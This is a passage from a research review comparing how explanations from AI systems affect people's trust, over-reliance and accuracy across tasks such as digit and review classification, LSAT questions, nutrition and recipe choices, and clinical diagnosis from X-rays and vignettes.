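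One group saw no explanation. A second saw three similar examples from the AI system's training data, and a third saw highlighting on the parts of the digit or review that had mattered most. The fourth saw what the researchers called a deductive explanation, which was a generated sentence for digits and a list of weighted words for reviews. The format of the deductive explanation changed with the domain, while that of the similar examples stayed much the same. The researchers also chose some items on which the AI system was certain and some on which it was not.

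They analysed the two domains separately, but their regression results can be converted into odds ratios and compared. In the table below, 1 means the odds were the same as with no explanation, 2 means the explanation doubled them, and 0.5 means it halved them.

| Explanation | AI system | Agreeing, digits | Agreeing, reviews | Correct, digits | Correct, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | Uncertain | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
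| Similar examples | Certain | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Highlighting | Uncertain | 5.3 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Highlighting | Certain | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Deductive | Uncertain | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Deductive | Certain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The agreement figures are very similar for digits and reviews. In both domains, highlighting made people much more likely to follow the AI system when it was uncertain and much less likely to follow it when it was certain. Designers would want the reverse, and Cau and colleagues could not explain the result. The three formats also rank in the same order in both domains at each level of certainty, though some of the gaps are tiny.

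The accuracy results have no such pattern. When the AI system was certain, similar examples cut the odds of a correct answer by almost 80% for digits, while for reviews the estimated effect was slightly positive and could easily be due to chance. A rough interaction test, which the researchers did not run, uses the published coefficients and puts the two effects about 3.7 standard errors apart (p ≈ 0.0002).

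The changes in agreement shown in the table help explain the changes in accuracy. People who identified digits without an explanation could often see for themselves that a prediction was wrong. Seeing similar examples led some people to abandon a correct answer, so agreement rose and accuracy fell. On reviews, the same format barely changed agreement with the AI, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to change. People judging reviews were also about as likely to agree with a wrong prediction as with a right one, which suggests they had trouble telling the two apart.

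These results come from very few items. The researchers selected 24 images and gave each explanation format its own eight, so each row of the table is based on only four digits. If one of the four happened to have misleading neighbours, similar examples would look worse than they are. The researchers chose the reviews in the same way. The small number of items weakens the accuracy results more than the agreement results, because a quirk of four digits is unlikely to recur in four unrelated reviews.

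Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, read the 2023 results as evidence that the domain changes how explanation styles affect performance. They therefore ran a new experiment in their own field, predictive process monitoring, which uses records of past cases to forecast how ongoing ones will turn out. The experiment tested three explanation formats with 179 people, using loan applications as the test case. If every field has to run its own experiment, a general principle would save little work.

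*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) compared a board-like game called Coloured Trails with a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the system and sometimes increased it. This is consistent with the persuasive effect of explanations in the digit and review tasks, and it raises the same concern about a task with medical content.

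Vered and colleagues also found that explanations cut completion time. In the study by Cau and colleagues, the median time was more than two and a half times as long with an explanation as without one in both domains, although part of the increase came from an extra question that only the groups given explanations answered. So the effect of an explanation on speed can be consistent across two domains in one study and reversed in another study. An explanation may save time when it replaces work the person would otherwise have done, and add time when it is one more thing to read. The alien experiments could not have shown this, because nobody could answer without reading the rules.

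### Pooling two tasks

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on loan approval with 146 people and one on screening job candidates with 96. It compared local explanations, which were feature attributions for the individual applicant, with "model-centric" explanations, which are meant to summarise how the model works overall.

When the AI system was right, and a correct decision therefore meant agreeing with it, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%. Cau and Spano describe this as an increase of about 6%, but the published coefficients imply a gain of 8 or 9 percentage points. High AI confidence had a larger effect, nearly tripling the odds.

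The researchers combined 472 loan decisions with 594 hiring decisions and estimated one effect for both, although they say that using two tasks strengthens the case that the findings hold more widely. They report no test of whether the explanation's effect differed between the two. A pooled gain of 9 points could come from a gain of 9 points in each task, which would support even the strongest sense of carrying over. It could also come from a gain of 20 points for loans and none for hiring, which would undermine even the weakest sense.

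The two tasks also used different contrasts. The "model-centric" explanations for hiring described the model's general behaviour, but those for loans were anchors, the kind of rule that Alufaisan and colleagues used to explain single predictions. *In Search of Verifiability* lists the Alufaisan experiment under feature importance. Researchers have therefore classified anchors as rules about a single case, summaries of a whole model and measures of feature importance. They have to agree on how to classify a format before they can ask whether it carries over.

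Cau and Spano also looked at cases where the AI system was wrong and unsure. They divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low and increased it among people who scored high. If this result is real, the same explanation can have opposite effects on two people doing the same task, so a difference between domains might only reflect who took part.

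The evidence for the reversal is thin, with 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041. The reported rates are also puzzling. In the text, local explanations cut over-reliance from 28% to 11% among low scorers, but the published coefficients for hiring imply a fall from 81% to 62%. An unreported difference between the two tasks might explain the gap, in which case the paper omits the comparison most useful for judging generalisation.

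### Picture puzzles and word puzzles

Language models can now explain almost anything in fluent prose, so the same free-text format can be used in any domain. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this format on Raven matrices, in which a person works out which shape completes a grid, and on written reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

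One hundred students solved ten matrices each, and 80 students answered ten LSAT questions each. The researchers divided the students into groups of 20 for each task and selected items so that the AI system was right on six and wrong on four. Depending on the group, students saw the system's answer alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with the probability the system had assigned to each option. Another group saw a heatmap for the matrices, and another saw expert-written explanations for the LSAT questions. The expert explanations came from *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), a study by Bansal and colleagues of whether people and AI systems do better together than apart.

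Students who solved the matrices without help got 24.6% right. With any form of AI support they got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and none of the additions was significantly better than the answer alone. On the LSAT, the additions mattered a great deal:

| Support on the LSAT questions | Correct | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
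| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations were the only support that raised students' scores above the 60% they would have got by copying every answer. They made people more likely both to accept good answers and to reject bad ones. On the matrices, people with these explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI system's errors, the lowest rate of any group, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The ranking of these two formats reversed between the puzzles, although the differences on the matrices were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

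The change in the size of the effect is easier to establish. On the LSAT, adding a language model's explanation to its answer raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. On the matrices, the published rates imply about 57% correct with the explanation, so adding it can't have changed accuracy by more than 3.5 points. With twenty people answering ten questions each, the standard error is about 3.5 points per group, if answers vary like coin tosses. The difference between the two gains is then at least 20 points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is nearly three times its standard error.

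Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit text-based problems. A student can check an argument about an LSAT passage against the passage itself and find the faulty step, but must first translate an argument about shapes into a mental picture.

This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge they can't separate it from other differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, explained the matrices, while the newer ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions. Claude had trouble counting shapes, so for some matrices the researchers had to tell it how many there were. Prose may be a poor format for visual puzzles, or these explanations may have been poor. Repeating the experiment on the same puzzles with a model that counts reliably could settle this.

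A smaller experiment measured how each step affected the same 27 students. On matrices, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI system's answer, but did not rise further when they saw an explanation (48.8%). Their confidence stayed flat after the answer and rose after the explanation.

### Seven scenarios and one kind of text

Truss and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering job prediction, credit risk, heart attacks, bicycle rentals, mortality, factory quality and faulty circuit boards. For each scenario, they took a chart that explained an AI system's behaviour and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a plain-English description to go beside it. In August 2026, 128 people rated all seven charts with and without the text.

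The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust in the prediction by 0.26. Understanding rose significantly in all seven scenarios, by 0.19 points (job prediction) to 0.53 points (circuit boards). The differences between scenarios were not statistically significant (interaction test, p = 0.43). An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave a similar average gain of 0.43.

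This is the best evidence so far that the direction of an effect can carry over to many subjects, but it is weaker evidence that its size does. Based on the overall standard error, the gains in any two scenarios would have to differ by about 0.3 points, nearly as much as the average gain, for the test to distinguish the difference from chance. One scenario could therefore have had twice the benefit of another without the test detecting it.

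Some of the variation may come from the rating scale. Without any text, people rated their understanding of the job prediction chart at about 4.2 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The circuit board chart started at 3.4. The gains are closer when measured as a share of the possible improvement: about 23% for job prediction, 22% for factory quality and 32% for circuit boards. Whether an effect is the same size in two domains can therefore depend on whether we measure it in points or as a share of the possible improvement.

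Each scenario had its own chart, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the chart type. Text might have been especially useful for factory quality because the chart was difficult, rather than because of the subject. Another experiment could separate the two effects, for example by showing each type of chart for both credit risk and heart attacks.

The texts also did more than explain the system. The one for circuit boards, where the gain was largest, told readers that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. That sentence could increase readers' trust in the system without improving their understanding of it. Truss and colleagues note that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding.

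They collected ratings, written comments and the time spent on each page but did not test decisions, so nobody knows whether the text would have improved choices in any of the seven scenarios. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching academic papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but their decisions were significantly worse.

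### What people know and what they have to lose

Familiarity and stakes are the two most common explanations for differences between domains. Both are harder to pin down than they look.

Familiarity with a subject can help people check an explanation, but it can also make them too confident to read it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) argue that much depends on how people reconcile the AI's information with their own intuition, which may come from domain knowledge, experience with the task or a sense of pattern. In the 27-person experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students with the least confidence in their own answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the most confidence. The researchers found no sign that this relationship depended on whether students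 saw prose or a heatmap, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

Cau and colleagues found that people's confidence often did not track their ability, which limits its use as a guide. On items that most people got wrong in a pilot study, only 35% of those judging digits and 14% of those judging reviews said they were not very confident. Almost everyone feels qualified to say whether a review is positive, and the same may be true of judgments about food. A home cook who is sure about dinner may ignore an explanation that a less confident person would use.

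Familiarity with explanations matters separately from familiarity with the subject. In the seven-scenario experiment, people who rarely used explanation tools gained more from the added text than frequent users did.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to be familiar or unfamiliar with a subject. A researcher could do this by teaching a randomly chosen half of the participants about spruce and fir before the experiment. If explanations then began to help that half, knowledge would be a much more likely cause than any other feature of the forest task.

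Stakes are easier to assign, but experiments often vary the seriousness of the subject rather than what participants personally stand to lose. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) points out that earlier studies compared serious subjects, such as loan defaults, with light ones, such as speed dating, but participants had little to lose in either. Someone who wrongly predicts a stranger's default in an online experiment still receives much the same pay. The paper's experiment instead puts participants under personal pressure in an ordinarily low-stakes task and examines how that pressure interacts with different explanation methods.

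Johnson expected the higher personal stakes in the block-creature experiment to reduce over-reliance by making people more critical of the AI system. Instead, over-reliance rose. Participants also deliberated longer, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

Johnson also analyzed cases in which a person first made the right diagnosis alone and then saw the AI system recommend the wrong one. In the low-stakes group, taking longer by one standard deviation roughly tripled the odds of keeping the right answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). Raising the stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, and 3.09 × 0.32 is about 1, so extra time no longer made any difference. These coefficients don't support Johnson's stronger claim that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

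Participants chose how long to take, so the time may reflect how hard they found a case rather than how carefully they thought. They also saw no explanations. Still, the result is a reason for caution about formats that work by slowing people down. A prompt to compare the evidence before accepting a recipe might improve the choice but might do nothing for someone who is afraid of making a fatal mistake.

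### Results side by side

| Study | Domains | What held | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | Reoffending, forest cover | No clear regularity across the two tasks | How effective explanations were, possibly because of prior knowledge |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Reoffending, income | Rules added no clear benefit to the prediction | The benefit of the prediction itself |
| Cau and colleagues | Digits, reviews | Most effects on agreement; the ranking of formats by agreement | Effects on accuracy |
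| Vered and colleagues | A game, simulated radiology | No reduction in over-reliance; faster completion | Over-reliance sometimes increased |
| Cau and Spano | Loans, hiring | Unknown, because the analysis pooled the tasks | Unknown |
| Cohen and colleagues | Visual puzzles, LSAT questions | The AI system's errors misled people more often than not | The benefit of a language model's explanation: about zero against 24 points |
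| Truss and colleagues | Seven scenarios | Higher ratings of understanding in all seven | Possibly the size, from 0.19 to 0.53 points |

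## Food and nutrition decisions

Unlike people choosing meals for aliens, people judging real meals can use what they know about food, so they have a chance of noticing when a system is wrong. In most of the experiments below, participants answer nutrition questions that have a right answer. In others, they choose a recipe they would like to cook, and the right answer depends partly on taste.

### Predicting the system or making the decision

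The 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues kept the subject the same and changed the task. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI system decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was wrong on six plates.

The explanations either showed four photographs of plates that the system classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either format could expose a mistake. For a plate of apples and beets, the system listed avocados and bacon. It also misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

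In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the system's decision, with the plate's true fat content on the screen. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations used both formats, one in each half of the session.

| Outcome | Predicting: examples | Predicting: ingredient lists | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredient lists |
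|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this format | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the system's output trusted and preferred the examples, while those making decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. The gaps in trust are small, but they differ by 3.3 standard errors, according to a rough calculation from the published test statistics. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

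Accuracy did not reverse between the two tasks. Examples and ingredient lists tied at 64% accuracy when people predicted the system's answers. When people made decisions, the formats differed clearly only on plates where the system was wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so a wrong answer on those plates meant following bad advice. People over-relied in this way 37% of the time with examples and 52% of the time with ingredient lists, the format they preferred. When the system was right, they scored 78% with examples and 81% with lists, a difference that chance could explain.

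Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal, since only the people making decisions could skip the explanations. Participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the examples. Those making decisions may have accepted the recommendation without working through the lists, perhaps assuming that a system that gave such detailed reasons must be competent. In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay attention to the explanations, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

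The two main experiments also differed in other ways. Participants who made decisions earned more, did not see the true fat content, and saw explanations that stated the recommendation. Still, such changes usually come with a move from a proxy task to a real one, and researchers have made similar comparisons in fraud detection.

Ratings from a task where people predict a model's output may favor the wrong explanation format, and two formats that tie on prediction can still differ in how well they help people catch errors. The study does not show that the format with better prediction scores leads to worse decisions, because neither format had better scores. The scores are also hard to interpret. Participants predicted the system correctly on 64% of the plates, but they would have reached 75% by ignoring the explanations and assuming the system was always right.

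The difficulty ratings in the alien experiments are the most vulnerable to this problem. Response times are a more reliable measure of how long it takes to work through a set of rules, but a person making a real decision may not work through the rules at all.

### Making people think first

If people skip explanations, a designer could change when the explanation appears instead of what it contains. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. They took this design principle from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose, and applied it to decisions about food.

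In the experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained each one by its carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

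Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the system's confidence when it was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing, which made people click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. All five designs used the same explanation. A comparison group had no AI system.

| Finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrates | No AI system | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
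|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the system when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the system was wrong, though people with no system still did best on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the published averages, accuracy fell by about 5 points on meals where the system was right. Those meals were three times as common, so the loss cancelled most of the 19-point gain on meals where it was wrong. Cognitive forcing would therefore be more useful where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, as it often does with drugs.

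People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the system was wrong, so satisfaction was again a poor guide to performance.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition the most, but whether it did depends on the measure. When the system was wrong, only this group became significantly better at choosing both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among those with a low need.

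Later experiments give mixed support for asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 experiment with 240 trainee teachers, the procedure that had people answer first also added a review stage, so the order alone may not explain the benefit. In the alien prescription task that Swaroop and colleagues used, the order clearly affected over-reliance only when people could see a timer.

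In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI system. When the system was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right. Across all questions, according to the published counts, accuracy rose from 65% to 68% after people saw the system's suggestions, while the system itself was right 78% of the time. Answering first did not stop people from giving up correct answers, but the study had no advice-first group, so it is unclear whether answering first made this less common.

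Chen and colleagues also compared six kinds of support, with 18 people using each. Their paper is inconsistent about whether text or visual explanations improved accuracy. Displaying confidence levels was the only support with a significant benefit in both the summary and the detailed results.

### What people learn from an explanation

An explanation could also teach people something that helps with their next decision. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, first in a pre-test, then with some form of help or feedback, and then in a final test.

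Three experiments each tested a different form of AI help. Every participant also answered some questions without AI help, then learned whether they were right and, for some of these questions, also saw an explanation. Each score below is the improvement since the pre-test divided by the largest improvement possible, so going from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5.

| AI help | People | Gain with the help | Gain on the final test | Final gain after right/wrong feedback only |
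|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved the immediate decision, but people learned from the AI system only when it gave an explanation and left them to work out the answer. In that case, they learned roughly as much as from feedback with an explanation. A replication with at least 270 people confirmed this. Gajos and Mamykina argue that people who already have a recommendation don't need to think about the reasons for it.

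The same sentence about avocados could therefore teach people something or almost nothing, depending on whether a recommendation came with it. A design principle that covered only wording or length would miss this. The clinical equivalent of giving the information without a recommendation would be to tell a doctor that a drug raises potassium levels and leave the choice of drug to the doctor.

This evidence alone does not justify adopting that design, because the AI system was always right. Gajos and Mamykina did not test whether people would catch a false explanation, or whether they would remember a true one a week later. They also tested the three forms of help in separate experiments, and only the version that gave an explanation alone had arrows pointing to it, which may have drawn people's attention. People with a high need for cognition learned more from that version than others did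 (0.39 against 0.26).

### Recipes and the problem of persuasion

A person who turns down a healthy soup because they dislike soup has not made an error. Researchers who study recipe suggestions therefore often measure something other than errors, such as whether people choose the healthier dish.

*Exploring the Effects of Natural Language Justifications in Food Recommender Systems* (Musto, Starke and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 500 people each chose between two recipes in three pairs. In each pair, one recipe came from a program that favoured healthy dishes and the other from a program that favoured popular ones. Without any text, people chose the healthy recipe 38.1% of the time. A separate text about each recipe raised this to 42.7%, but the increase was not significant. A text comparing the two recipes raised it to 51.1%, with a significant effect for first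 courses, second courses and desserts alike. The comparative text also did better than the separate texts, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors (p ≈ 0.009).

Musto and colleagues call these texts justifications, meaning that they describe why a user might want a suggestion. They use "explanation" for a description of how the system produced it. They state that their aim was to persuade. Their sample texts use the same fact both for and against a dish. One warns that the saturated fat in a plate of spaghetti raises the risk of heart disease, while another presents the same 8.7 grams of fat as a source of energy that could help a stressed diner.

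Language models make such texts easier to produce and personalise. In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write explanations that would "convince" each user to prepare healthy recipes and avoid unhealthy ones, based on details such as the user's weight and sleep. In an experiment with 240 people, the explanations improved the health score of the chosen recipe by 1.16 points on a scale from 4 to 12, compared with no label. Simple traffic-light labels for fat, sugar and salt improved it by 1.12 points. One sample explanation recommends a 142-calorie dish of collard greens both for maintaining a healthy weight and for gaining weight. GPT-3.5 was already old by 2025, and a newer model might avoid this contradiction, but it would still be instructed to persuade.

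Persuasive explanations can make people accept bad suggestions as well as good ones. This does little harm if the system only promotes healthy food to people who want to eat healthily, but it is a serious problem if the system is sometimes wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment outside food in which language-model explanations increased people's reliance on predictions, mostly incorrect ones, without meaningfully changing accuracy.

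Other evaluations of recipe explanations rely on opinion. For *A Lay User Explainable Food Recommendation System* (2026), 19 people rated texts from four language models and chose their favourites. These ratings can show which text people like to read, but the 2020 nutrition experiments suggest that the text they prefer may not be the one that helps them most.

De Croon, Segovia-Lizano and colleagues (2025), in *An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment*, put explanations into an app for a company restaurant. The app showed employees that 65% of a meal's score came from their nutritional profile, 25% from their past choices and 10% from its popularity with similar users. Employees who kept using the app said they understood the suggestions better and felt in control, but what they liked still often differed from what was nutritionally best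 for them. Of the 136 employees, 77% had dropped out after seven weeks, so those who stayed were probably unusually motivated. In an earlier trial of the app, one user wanted to know something more basic, which was what Alfredo sauce contained.

Getting advice to people does not necessarily change what they eat. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in child nutrition and eating behavior*, describes a randomised trial in which researchers offered a text-message chatbot to some of 7,890 adolescents. About 63% of those offered it joined, but diets did not improve in the group that received the offer. The risks of newer language-model advisers are uncertain. Another 2026 review, *When the Algorithm Becomes the Dietitian*, hypothesises that unreviewed advice will contain more clinically serious errors than advice checked by dietitians, and leaves this for future studies to test.

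### Where food stops resembling medicine

The most obvious difference between food and clinical decisions is the stakes. Gajos and Mamykina caution that their participants had no special expertise and made inconsequential decisions, and that experts facing serious consequences might think harder about an AI system's output. In Johnson's experiment with imaginary patients, however, higher stakes increased over-reliance. Food studies therefore leave open whether the higher stakes of clinical decisions would increase or reduce over-reliance.

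Personal preference makes the recipe studies less applicable to clinical decisions than the nutrition studies, because a meal's fat content does not depend on preference. Patients also have preferences, for instance about side effects, but a doctor who accepts recommendations more often does not necessarily prescribe better. If an explanation format succeeds by making recipes more appealing, that is little evidence that it would improve prescribing.

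Food can also provide quick feedback. The child nutrition review mentions children who rejected a carrot-peel pie made to ChatGPT's recipe, partly because of its unfamiliar taste and texture. Someone can learn to distrust a recipe app after a few bad dinners, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to see whether a drug works, and the patient may recover or get worse for other reasons. But the quick feedback is only about taste; a diet's effect on the heart takes years to appear. Gajos and Mamykina withheld the correct answers to AI-assisted questions until the end of the session, so in this respect their nutrition quiz is closer to prescribing than an ordinary choice of dinner is.

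## Clinical decisions and other professional work

Unlike participants in the alien experiments, a doctor reading an X-ray has a trained opinion of their own. In principle, this should help doctors notice when an explanation doesn't fit the case. Researchers test this by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong advice, usually on short written cases with known answers (vignettes).

### Early results from diagnosis and prescribing

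Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, watched seven primary care clinicians diagnose balance disorders with a mock-up system that was wrong in half the vignettes. Four clinicians saw every fact behind each suggestion, including the patient's history and symptoms, while the other three saw only the examination results.

Clinicians with the full list accepted 11 of 15 wrong suggestions, compared with 7 of 12 for those with the short list. They also rejected fewer right ones (1 of 13 against 3 of 12), so both groups made the right decision just under 60% of the time. One clinician with the full list said, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Clinicians with the short list assumed that the system had ignored the patient's history, though one of them accepted all eight suggestions. With only seven people in the study, the link between detail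 and over-reliance was only a hypothesis.

The closest real counterpart to the alien medicines is a study of antidepressants. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose drugs for patients in 17 vignettes. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient: 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst. A simulated system recommended a drug in 12 of the vignettes and was wrong in a third of those.

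Some recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the system. Others came with prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A placebo explanation stated only that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
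| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four patient facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357. Right advice did not significantly improve on that, and wrong advice lowered it. Jacobs and colleagues singled out the explanation that gave four patient facts, because clinicians who saw it with wrong advice scored significantly lower than they did with no advice. The better comparison is with the same wrong advice and no explanation. That difference is 0.036, or about one standard error by a rough calculation from the published intervals, so the wrong advice alone may account for the whole drop.

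Drug choices varied far more between clinicians than between explanations. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves "extremely familiar".

### Heatmaps, boxes and example images

For medical images, a common explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised test of heatmaps on chest X-rays. In the test, 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail.

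The participants were right 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. Heatmaps therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, but this difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, everyone judged the two cases without AI first, so practice could explain part of the gain from the accurate model, but not the difference between heatmaps and no heatmaps.

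Another chest X-ray experiment, with 220 US physicians, compared two explanation formats. One drew a box around the suspicious area. The other, an example-based explanation, showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's. Each physician judged eight cases and received correct advice on six and wrong advice on two.

| Outcome | Box | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
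| Correct diagnosis, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

Physicians were faster with the box, and they were more accurate with it when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, they misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the cases with either format, but there were too few such cases to detect a modest difference. They rated the two formats as about equally useful, so a survey would not have revealed the box's advantage. Every physician saw an explanation, so it is unclear whether either format was better than the advice alone.

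The box's advantage also depended on the doctor's specialty. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with the box only if the system reported low confidence, while internal and emergency medicine physicians did better with it only if the system reported high confidence. The researchers also drew tighter boxes when confidence was high, so the reported confidence may not fully explain these results. Still, the two groups saw the same formats and images and benefited from the box under opposite conditions, which is a reason not to treat clinicians as one audience.

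The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

An explanation can also be accurate when the advice is wrong, or inaccurate when the advice is right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared textual and visual explanations in clinical decision support and found that they helped when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. Mismatches did harm because inaccurate explanations undermined good advice and accurate ones led people to accept bad advice. Making an explanation more accurate therefore does not always protect against error, since true statements about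 an image can accompany a wrong diagnosis.

### Advice from language models

Language models can present a diagnosis in almost any written form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three such forms on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, typing an answer instead of choosing from a list. A control group had no AI advice, and the others saw unedited output from GPT-4.

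| Format | Average length | Model correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points |

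Step-by-step reasoning also did better than the single diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and the list of five, by 9.7. But asking GPT-4 to reason in steps made its answers better as well as longer, so radiologists in that group had better advice. Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step format still did better. When they kept only the cases on which the model did equally well in all three formats, the step-by-step format's advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, radiologists scored 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the steps. These figures appear to come from only eight of the 20 cases, and the researchers point out that the restriction drops the cases where support made the most difference.

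Spitzer and colleagues believe that visible reasoning helps radiologists judge whether the model is right. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis as their own can be used to check this.

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
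| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

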